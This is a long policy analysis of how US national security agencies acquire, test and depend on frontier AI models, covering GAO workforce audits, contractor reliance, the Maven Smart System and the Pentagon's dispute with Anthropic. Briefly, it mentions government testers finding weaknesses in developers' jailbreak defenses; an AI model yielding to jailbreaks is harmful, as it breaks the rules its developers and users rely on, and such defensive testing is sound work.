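# Technical expertise on frontier AI in defense, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies

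## What the agencies need to know about frontier AI, and how the gap is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current examples include Claude, GPT and Gemini, which write text and software, analyze documents and images, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The handful of companies that build them, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They train a very large neural network on vast amounts of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They do not program each ability individually, so even they learn much of what a new model can do, and where it fails, by testing it.

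National security agencies (defense ministries and armed forces, intelligence services and foreign ministries) have to buy frontier AI models, use them and judge what other countries will do with them. Few of their own staff have trained one. The agencies lack in-house expertise, meaning technical knowledge held by their own civilian or military staff rather than by contractors and advisers.

Governments were in a somewhat different position with earlier military technologies. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024), then President Biden's national security adviser, pointed out that the US government shaped the early development of nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Three months later, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he added that this work also takes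 place outside the system of security clearances, which allow people to see classified information after a background investigation. NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) reports that the federal government's share of US research and development funding fell from 67% in 1964 to 18% in 2022, while business's share rose from 31% to 75%. These figures cover research of every kind, so they provide background to the AI case but little evidence about it.

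A government that pays for a weapon's development can usually demand the designs and talk to the designers, but with frontier models it is only a customer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies produced 87 and universities produced one. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive. The developers of 80 of the 95 did not release the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, the amount of training data or the training time of several of their largest models, so officials cannot understand these systems from published information alone.

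Several American agencies recur below. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War under an executive order, runs the armed services and several intelligence agencies. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) in autumn 2026, leads AI policy across the department. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects classified systems. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known since autumn 2026 as CAISSI, tests frontier models. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) defines the occupations of the federal civil service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits all of them for Congress.

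### Five tasks

The term "AI expertise" is too broad to plan with, because negotiating a software license and estimating China's computing power require very different knowledge.

An agency is an informed buyer when its own staff can turn a need into requirements that bind the supplier, compare bids on technical merit, settle who owns the data and the outputs, and reject a product that does not work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes the difficulty the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, had with Maven, a system that picks out objects in images and video. Agency officials told auditors that they had trouble determining before the award which intellectual property and data rights the government needed to keep later competition open. They brought lawyers, program staff and contracting officers together for two days to work this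 out, and afterwards still wanted more training on the contract clauses.

Using a model takes less theory and more judgment. The Wall Street Journal has reported that the Department of Defense used Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) mentions the case. A planner in such an operation should know that a model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, and what to check against other sources before anyone acts.

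Testing means running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The clearest American example is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs the NSA and other agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for a short period of up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. When a model fails a hacking task, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Telling which is the case takes someone with a lot of experience with similar models. Testing capacity can also shrink quickly. After the Pentagon's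 weapons-testing office lost much of its staff in 2025, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). That office covers weapons of all sorts, so the finding bears on AI only indirectly.

A rival's progress is harder to judge in AI than in nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need enrichment facilities and leave radiological traces, as a former Pentagon official observes in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, while AI analysts often have to start from published test scores. In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the best American ones; by March 2026, Anthropic's top model led its best Chinese competitor by 2.7 percentage points, according to figures Quartz took from the Stanford report. A competent analyst can interpret a gap of that size by assessing whether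 the test tracks general ability, how much computing power the model took to train, and whether its maker could repeat the result. The computing power usually has to be estimated. Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI calculates it from the chips and their running time or from the model's architecture, and when it has neither, compares the model's test scores with those of models whose figures are public. Each method involves assumptions, and a reader who has never seen a training run will struggle to tell which are weak.

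The same problem arises in negotiation, where an official must know which promises the other side could break without being noticed. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even this declaration of principle took nearly a year to agree on, Sullivan recalled in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*. A cap on the size of training runs would also require a way to check their size, so diplomats would have to know how far to trust estimates like Epoch AI's.

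### Four levels of skill

The depth of knowledge needed also varies. General literacy means knowing what a model is, that it sometimes invents facts, and what information not to type into it. Skilled use means getting good work out of a model in one's own job and catching its mistakes. Engineering means connecting models to an agency's data and software, securing the resulting system and measuring whether it works. Research-level understanding covers how developers train frontier models and why the models fail, and people mostly acquire it by helping to train one.

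Nearly everyone in an agency would benefit from AI literacy, and analysts and planners need to use AI skillfully. Agencies need engineers as well as lawyers to buy AI systems. Testing frontier models and assessing a rival's models depend most on research-level understanding, and negotiators need to be able to consult at least one person who has it.

Research-level understanding is almost certainly the scarcest kind of AI expertise in government, though the evidence is indirect because the available counts do not separate it from other kinds. Frontier models are trained inside a few companies that publish less about the training each year. The Department of Defense judged several years ago that it could not yet compete with industry for large numbers of experienced, top-tier AI staff. Brookings found that only about 1,600 of more than 56,000 federal technical job listings since 2016 mentioned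 AI capabilities, and a listing that mentions AI usually does not ask for someone who has trained a frontier model. An agency may need only a few dozen people at this level, which makes the shortage look easier to fix than headlines about "AI talent" suggest, but also means that a handful of resignations can bring it back.

### GAO's audit of the Pentagon's AI workforce

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), the most thorough attempt to measure the gap, showed that the Department of Defense could not measure it. Auditors spent almost two years reading laws, strategies and personnel plans and interviewing officials at OPM, the five military services and six organizations that do AI work, including the NSA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. They chose the six partly for their good reputation in AI and warned that the sample does not generalize. The auditors checked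 whether the department had taken its usual steps to count a workforce, but did not count experts themselves. Those steps are to write a standard definition and then mark the people and posts that fit it with a code in the department's personnel systems.

In 2020 the Defense Department sorted its whole workforce into six "archetypes" according to the AI training each group needed. In September 2022 it added five AI work roles, each with a three-digit code, to its catalog of cyber jobs: machine learning specialist, test and evaluation specialist, risk and ethics specialist, adoption specialist and innovation leader. But the department had not assigned anyone to load the codes into its personnel systems, set a deadline for finishing, or decided what qualifications the roles required. The CDAO was waiting for OPM to finish its guidance on classifying AI work, a delay that GAO thought unnecessary.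 Some agencies improvised. Managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for instance, searched personnel records for keywords to find AI staff.

The auditors recommended that the CDAO assign responsibility for the remaining steps and set a timeline, and that the department align its civilian personnel plan with its strategy and use AI terms consistently. The department partially agreed with each recommendation. It also objected that the auditors had confused work roles with civil service occupations, but the auditors replied that the department had not explained how.

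After three years, the department has made little progress. When GAO last described the status of the recommendations in detail, the first two were still open and the third was only partly met. In an August 2024 plan, the department promised to code the work roles by September 2026 and finish the related guidance by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further update. The workforce recommendations remained open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). On October 14, in a new report also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

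Even a finished coding exercise would leave much of the question unanswered. The department drew up its five roles two months before ChatGPT's release. The specialist role covers designing, developing and modifying AI applications, so the same code could apply to both an engineer who adapts an image classifier and a researcher who has trained a frontier model.

### What the counts can and cannot show

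Vacancy figures at least have a clear meaning, since they count the posts an office decided it needed and has not filled. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a Pentagon oversight office had filled three of 10 posts. That is a real shortfall, but the figure doesn't show whether 10 was the right number or how good the three are. Agencies can also leave vacant posts out of their counts. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reports that the Department of Homeland Security once said it had coded 95% of its cybersecurity positions, but auditors put the figure at 79% because the department had omitted the vacant ones.

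Job titles are an unreliable guide to who works on AI. Brookings notes that some recent federal listings for work on AI adoption never mention AI, so a search for the word misses them. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues, 2021) covers people with AI skills who work under other job titles. Listings are more useful for measuring demand. Those that specified AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, and from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026 agencies posted only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise. These figures don't measure hiring, and they leave out uniformed personnel and contractors. The omission of contractors matters because they were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI projects whose origins agencies disclosed.

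Survey results depend on who answers. The Pentagon's AI office at the time surveyed 110 civilians who had described themselves as doing AI work, and 93 replied. About a quarter were operations researchers, and the rest included a few meteorologists. The survey is a useful hint about where AI work is done, but it didn't measure how many people in the department do that work or whether any of them understands a frontier model.

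The services are hard to compare because each recruits and trains its own people and some are further along than others, as CSET's *DOD's Emerging Digital Workforce* (2023) describes. These numbers also go out of date quickly. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that 22 of 40 defense components had planned civilian staff cuts in at least one fiscal year from 2023 to 2025.

Looking at what happened when an agency had to do one of the five tasks may be more informative than a headcount. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier of a system to help process benefits claims because they lacked technical expertise. GAO chose the 13 purchases it studied for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common such problems are. But officials at all five agencies in the review, including Defense, said limited access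 to technical experts was a problem in buying AI.

### Four answers

Some would have agencies hire experts directly, using special hiring authorities (legal powers to hire or pay outside the ordinary civil service rules) where normal salaries are too low. Others would have agencies rely on companies and contractors, who already employ the people who know the models best. A third group would rather borrow outsiders for short periods through advisory panels, fellowships or term appointments (fixed-term government jobs, usually lasting one to four years). A fourth would train current staff, who know the mission and often hold the clearances, including the Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (TS/SCI) that most intelligence work requires.

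## The case for experts on the government's own payroll

In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to study what the technology would mean for defense. Its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* describes the 15 members as technologists, national security professionals, business executives and academic leaders. *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of NSCAI's March 2021 final report, describes an "alarming talent deficit" at the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and calls it the greatest impediment to making the United States ready for AI by 2025.

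The commissioners thought technical people stayed away mainly because they believed, often correctly, that they would struggle to do meaningful work in government with modern tools. They considered pay a lesser cause. The evidence for that ranking was thin, since the commission cited only its staff's discussions with two Pentagon bodies in May 2019. The commission also wrote 20 months before ChatGPT, and it used "digital talent" to mean software developers and data scientists as well as AI specialists. Its diagnosis therefore applies better to a shortage of engineers than to a shortage of people who have trained frontier models.

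Two think tanks have since made the case with frontier models in mind. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, written by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security in November 2025, describes AI risk as a "public problem in private hands" because the government has the duty to protect the country but the companies have the technical knowledge. In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, published *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood. The brief argues that only the federal government can comprehensively assess models for abilities that matter to national security, and that it lacks the staff to do so.

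Supporters of in-house expertise make four main arguments, about procurement, conflicts of interest, secrecy and emergencies. Not all of these arguments support hiring the same kind of expert.

### Buying and testing

A supplier tells an agency what its model can do and provides test scores to support the claim. If nobody at the agency can run their own test, officials have to take the supplier's word or pay someone else to check. This lack of expertise affects every step of the purchase, from writing the requirements to accepting the finished system. By the time officials discover a mistake, the contract may not allow them to fix it. NSCAI added that the problem gets worse over time, because agencies that get all their digital expertise from contractors eventually understand too little to make good purchases without them. The commission took this argument from a 2015 article by William LaPlante,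 then the Air Force's head of acquisition, about buying weapons.

Some of the purchases that GAO examined in 2026 fit this account better than others. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a system that assesses disaster damage, then found it could not share the results with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the data rights, a problem that a good contracts lawyer might have prevented. Another team at the agency knew what it wanted but ran out of time, so it used an existing contract to meet its deadline and could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. The clearest support comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), where officials buying a system to detect unusual network activity had trouble getting access to data scientists and reported delays as a result.

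The argument also assumes that the buyer's own staff must be able to test. An agency could use an independent laboratory, or one agency could test on behalf of the rest, but someone on the buyer's side would still have to choose the right test and understand the result. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, cites US states that cut their technical staff as a warning. It concludes that governments can outsource services but must keep enough technologists to be smart buyers.

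A small team cannot cover the field. When GAO was choosing purchases to study, the Pentagon's classified list of AI-related activities had more than 200 entries. CAISI, which tests models for the whole government, had 20 to 30 full-time staff in March 2026 and "more missions than people", according to Salvador and colleagues. They propose making it a "technical strike team" that helps other agencies with their hardest problems, with a budget of $50–100 million a year. Egan and colleagues proposed $59.2 million, compared with the $10–20 million it received in fiscal year 2025. More money would let CAISI take on more cases, but an agency will ask for help only if someone there recognizes that a purchase needs it.

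### Judgments that a seller should not make

Decisions such as whether to use force or how to rate a foreign threat commit the whole country, so the people who make them should answer to the public and should not profit from the result. But an official who depends entirely on a company's knowledge makes the decision only formally. In 2011 OFPP, the White House office for federal procurement policy, told civilian agencies that government action should result from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials". It reserved combat for government personnel and warned that an official's approval must not be a "rubber stamp", meaning approval by someone who cannot evaluate a contractor's draft or consider alternatives to it.

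OFPP allowed contractors to give advice and even to write the technical evaluation of competing bids, provided that officials had the time and knowledge to assess the contractors' work independently. The conflict-of-interest argument therefore requires enough in-house expertise to disagree with a company, which is much less than an agency would need to replace one.

Egan and colleagues give two examples of companies' interests diverging from the public's. In 2024 Google promised to report publicly on what its models could do and on how outsiders had helped assess their risks, but it published only a brief document three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and took more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Lawyers reportedly advised another frontier developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose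 it to liability or regulation. Both cases show that a company may hold back information when sharing it is against its interests, but not that its technical advice is wrong. The commission still took the danger of bias seriously. Defense One (2021) reported that Eric Horvitz, a commissioner and Microsoft executive, abstained from developing recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector.

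Government employees have interests too. A team that has spent five years building a tool has its budget and reputation at stake, and may be slow to admit that a commercial product works better. The danger grows if agencies build more for themselves, as some advocates want. In the Niskanen Center's *Vendor Capture and the Limits of Fast Government Reform*, a longtime critic of outsourcing argues that agencies should be good at designing and building their own digital tools. NSCAI took the narrower position that government should not outsource all development, which leaves room to buy most things.

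Separating the testers from the builders would also help. Egan and colleagues want the main testing team to be at CAISI, in the Commerce Department, which does not run the Pentagon's software projects. This creates a different conflict of interest, because developers give CAISI information and early access voluntarily. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that its success therefore depends on staying on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

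### Secrets

To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct and which would matter to a weapon designer. Much of that knowledge is secret, so most of a frontier developer's staff cannot see it. The weapons scientists who can see it may not know how to get the best performance out of a model. The government therefore needs people who understand both weapons and models, or at least experts in each who can work together in a secure room.

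The second arrangement already exists. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, to assess its models for nuclear risks. The government also has 44 federally funded research and development centers, which are outside organizations with special access to official data and facilities. Egan and colleagues recommend using one of them, run by the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, to bring in more technical talent. They insist that such centers should complement internal expertise because officials will have to limit the secret work done outside. This concern is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument for hiring people with clearances than for putting them all on the government's payroll.

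Secrecy also makes it harder for experts to stay current. Salvador and colleagues write that AI papers become obsolete shortly after publication and that a new best model appears every month. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer for a secure government office also loses access to the training methods that companies don't publish. After two years, that person's knowledge of how developers train models may be out of date.

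Salvador and colleagues would keep knowledge current through turnover, with one- to two-year government terms and a reserve whose members could serve up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. NSCAI proposed a similar reserve with a minimum of 38 days. But under both proposals, someone who expects to return to a developer next year would still have the commercial interest that using in-house staff was supposed to avoid.

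Regular access to new models may be a better remedy. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that working with CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Government testers can evidently still find problems that developers have missed, at least when developers give them access.

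### Emergencies

An emergency may leave no time to recruit experts. In 2024 CISA gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product after its maker disclosed a critical flaw. During an incident involving AI, officials might have to work out just as quickly whether an attacker had compromised a model, someone was using a model to attack other systems, or the model had simply failed, because each would call for a different response. Experts already in government know its systems and the people who run them, and those in sensitive posts already hold clearances.

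Egan and colleagues offer the Cyber Response Group, which a presidential memorandum established in 2016, as a model. It brings senior security officials together regularly, so they have settled many questions of responsibility before an emergency begins. When a serious incident occurs, they can set up a separate group to run the response, as they did in 2020 after hackers broke into federal networks through SolarWinds software.

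But AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power would probably notice an AI incident first. They would also have the activity records, the model and the engineers who built it. Egan and colleagues accept this, and want the companies to help write the government's response plans and join its exercises. A government expert's first useful step might well be to call the developer. The expert would still be valuable for asking the right questions and spotting doubtful answers, especially if the developer's product had caused the incident. It is hard to estimate how much difference this would make, because the precedents come from cybersecurity, where officials have decades of experience and the failures are better understood.

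### The strong claim and the modest one

In its strong form, the case for in-house experts is that every national security agency needs its own AI researchers. A more modest version holds that every agency needs enough knowledgeable people to question its suppliers, with much deeper expertise maintained in one or two places in government.

Supporters of hiring often move between the two claims. In CENSA (2020), a working group responding to NSCAI's earlier recommendations estimated that the national security agencies needed hundreds of AI experts. Salvador and colleagues suggest a special hiring authority under which an agency could take on up to 20. If a dozen agencies each hired 20, they would have to recruit 240 experts, roughly ten times CAISI's staff in March 2026, at salaries far below the industry's. Egan and colleagues are closer to the modest claim. They want all agencies to expand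 their AI expertise but think that keeping up with the most advanced models requires a concentrated group of specialists, which they would build up at CAISI. NSCAI wanted technical corps in departments and selected agencies but conceded that the government could not solve the shortage through recruitment.

The four arguments mostly support the modest claim. Buying well and resisting a seller's influence both require someone in each agency who can ask hard questions. Secret tests and emergencies require greater skill, but only in agencies that hold the secrets or where an incident is likely.

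Salvador and colleagues illustrate the harm of having no experts with the current shortage of electricity for data centers, which they argue a small office tracking the growth of AI computing could have predicted years in advance. They compare such an office to Epoch AI, which works outside government and publishes its research. Officials could therefore have made the forecast without secret information or experience of training a frontier model, as long as someone had the job of reading the research and the standing to be heard.

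The strong claim would be more convincing if agencies' problems turned out to be too different for a shared team to handle. CAISI's record of requests from other agencies could help settle this. If requests go unanswered because the center is short of staff, a larger center would solve the problem. If its staff answer but don't understand the intelligence or military work well enough to be useful, the agencies need their own researchers.

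Once agencies have several years of purchasing records, auditors could also test whether those with their own researchers reject more bad products and negotiate better terms than those that borrow experts. GAO found that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and all four agreed to start.

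A direct trial would be quicker. Researchers from an agency and from CAISI could separately test the same model for the same mission, and an outside judge could count the serious failures each group found. If the testers included people who had left frontier developers one, three and five years earlier, the trial would also give a first measurement of how fast their knowledge goes out of date.

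## The case for relying on companies and contractors

Others accept that a few companies have most of the knowledge and conclude that agencies should buy it from them. When a frontier developer releases a better model, its customers can switch to it, while a government team with its own system would have to repeat the development work or fall behind.

The Pentagon has adopted much of this reasoning. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026), including the AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the military's transformation as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". Hegseth also chose Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private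 sector, to run the CDAO. Members of Stanley's team came from the private sector too (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Even a department committed to commercial AI evidently wanted some people with company experience on its own staff.

Some officials GAO interviewed for its April 2026 review support the argument from speed. Army officials said the traditional approach of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit AI. A senior official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned against committing to the next AltaVista. An agency can avoid that more easily if it rents its models.

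But the government can also be slow to buy. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer new. Agencies can save time by ordering through existing contracts, and the Pentagon has the Defense Innovation Unit to buy commercial technology faster. The advantage of buying therefore depends a good deal on how an agency buys.

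A supplier can also send engineers to work alongside users within weeks of signing a contract, whereas an agency would first have to hire its own. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the quality of a supplier's services affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. If they are right, good on-site engineers may be the most valuable thing an agency buys, and the agency loses them when it changes suppliers.

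### Who does what

In a typical purchase, the officials who need a system first study the market, write the requirement and ask for bids. Officials then compare the offers, negotiate and choose a winner. The company builds or adapts the system and usually maintains it, while officials monitor its performance and manage the contract. Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for continuing services of this kind.

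The company that signs the contract often did not train the model. The Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms in March 2025, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. Anthropic handed over the model, and cloud companies and the department tested it before approving it for use. Contractors also built Claude into their own products. In this arrangement, the developer understands the model, the contractor understands how it connects to the agency's data, and the agency's staff understand the mission. An official with a technical question may have to go through the contractor to reach the developer.

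Suppliers sometimes add AI that an agency did not request. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot. GAO found that agencies can get upgrades sooner this way, but if the contract has no terms on AI, they risk unexpected costs and a model that becomes less reliable over time.

The Pentagon can also use "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from the ordinary procurement rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with four leading AI companies. These agreements give both sides more freedom to negotiate, but with somewhat less transparency and accountability.

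### Why buyers learn the rules better than the technology

A federal buyer has to know when to use a fixed price and when to reimburse costs, which existing contracts are open to the agency, and who will own the results. The purchasing rules were also changing in 2025, when the president ordered agencies to prefer commercial products, move more of their purchasing to GSA and prepare for an overhaul of the main procurement regulation. A contracting officer with limited time for training has good reason to spend it on the rules, because they are useful in every purchase, while knowledge of a particular model may be out of date by the next one.

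The division of labor reinforces this, because engineers learn mainly by building systems and repairing them when they fail, and under these contracts the supplier's staff do both. The agency's staff get more practice at writing requirements and checking whether a company has met them. This is an inference from how the work is organized, since the GAO review did not test what procurement staff know about AI.

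Besides the shortage of experts, the five agencies in GAO's review reported trouble with data and intellectual property rights, slow procurement, requirements, testing and price. Between October 2024 and April 2026, the auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, interviewed the officials involved, and also spoke to officials at the Commerce Department. All five agencies reported every one of these problems, but that partly reflects GAO's method. GAO first picked out the problems that most of the agencies had raised, and then confirmed that the others had them too.

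An informed buyer can refuse a high price. Companies proposed license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for an AI system to improve targeting on the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle, which would have come to more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused, which took arithmetic and a willingness to turn down the offer more than expertise in AI research. Testing AI systems requires more technical expertise. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, told the auditors that well-defined tests suitable for every AI service do not yet exist, so a buyer cannot simply order one.

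GAO also found that agencies were losing much of what they learned. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers because the improvement did not justify the cost. Officials recorded no lessons, although the department has several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency noticed that the disaster-damage system did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. They told the supplier but did not record the problem for colleagues elsewhere in the agency. The supplier could use this information to improve its product, but the next official to use the same contract might have to discover the flaw again.

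None of the four departments and agencies required its staff to record such lessons, and officials at all of them said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. This is a serious weakness in the case for contractors. An agency can do without engineers who build models if its buyers get better with each purchase, but the review gives little sign that this routinely happens.

### The Maven Smart System

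Maven is a partial exception. It began as Project Maven, an effort to analyze drone footage with AI, and Google worked on it until its engineers revolted in 2018. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now uses it to find possible targets, which people then assess.

Officials at that agency told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted results quickly. As a result, they could not hold companies to the weekly deliveries that this style of software development depends on. They have since written more specific requirements into each round of contracts and given several companies small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. They also added computer scientists, software engineers and testing specialists to the teams that make the main decisions. These specialists are part of the reason Maven's managers became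 better customers, so its history supports both buying from companies and having in-house experts.

Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the software military users use to work with Maven. Its Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other national security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, according to a wire report carried by WDEZ. Palantir had built Claude into the system, so when the Pentagon banned Claude in early 2026, the company had to find another model and rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon staff stood to lose the agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) they had created to sift through large amounts of data, and some delayed the change because they were still using Claude.

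The department could decide which models were acceptable and order one removed, but it needed Palantir to make the change. Palantir seems to have done so fairly quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". Supporters of contracting can reasonably cite this as evidence that a capable supplier can handle a sudden change. But replacing Palantir itself would depend on the data and intellectual property rights that Maven's officials found hard to work out.

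### The dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and it was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for tasks such as analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

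In fall 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. The January strategy required a similar clause in the department's AI contracts.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on March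 3. In a preliminary injunction later that month, the federal court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

Anthropic challenged the designation under two different laws and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had misused a procurement law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold Claude's exclusion under a separate law from 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over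 Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse expects the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The dispute also concerned how much control a supplier has over a model it has already delivered. In a memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems, or see what users type into it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department can test before accepting. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had such access.

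The department had taken part in testing Claude, and Michael wrote the memorandum in the middle of an angry negotiation, so it does not prove that the department failed to understand what it had bought. But its claims were technical, and an engineer familiar with the installation could have checked them in an afternoon. The Northern District of California found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could have carried out the threat.

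The department depended mainly on having a replacement ready. In February a Pentagon official conceded to Axios that it would be hard to replace Claude quickly because the other companies were behind in specialized government applications. The military reportedly used Claude in the Iran war after the ban (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*), although the phase-out period left room for that. In March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. More than a week after that period ended, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved. Meanwhile, news outlets reported in April that the NSA had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities. Anthropic had briefed officials on the model before making it available to outsiders.

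Defenders of the Pentagon are concerned about a different kind of dependence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a strong argument for settling the terms before an agency builds its operations around a model. It is a weaker argument for the designation, because the department could have ended the contract instead, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

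Anthropic's arguments in the negotiation also mixed technical advice with the company's values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the company had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values. An official can reject the appeal to values on principle, but can judge the claim about reliability only by testing Claude in realistic conditions, with staff who know how to get the best out of it and where it is likely to fail.

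### Several suppliers instead of one

Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. He wants several models available because the best one can change from month to month. Competition helped the department in this case. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the ban, and by September users of the Maven Smart System had both ChatGPT and Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

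Competing companies may still object to the same military uses. Executives at OpenAI and Google share some of Anthropic's concerns about military use, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), and may fear a repeat of the staff revolt that drove Google out of Project Maven. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing two at once would leave the department with few good alternatives.

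Having several models also creates more work for the buyer, because someone has to test each new version and keep the agency's tools working with more than one model. Otherwise, changing suppliers will again take months. Michael told Vincent that users liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Those impressions are useful, but an analyst also needs to know how often each model is wrong. GSA has started to collect such evidence by running leading models through the same tests over time, partly to see whether new versions are worth their higher prices.

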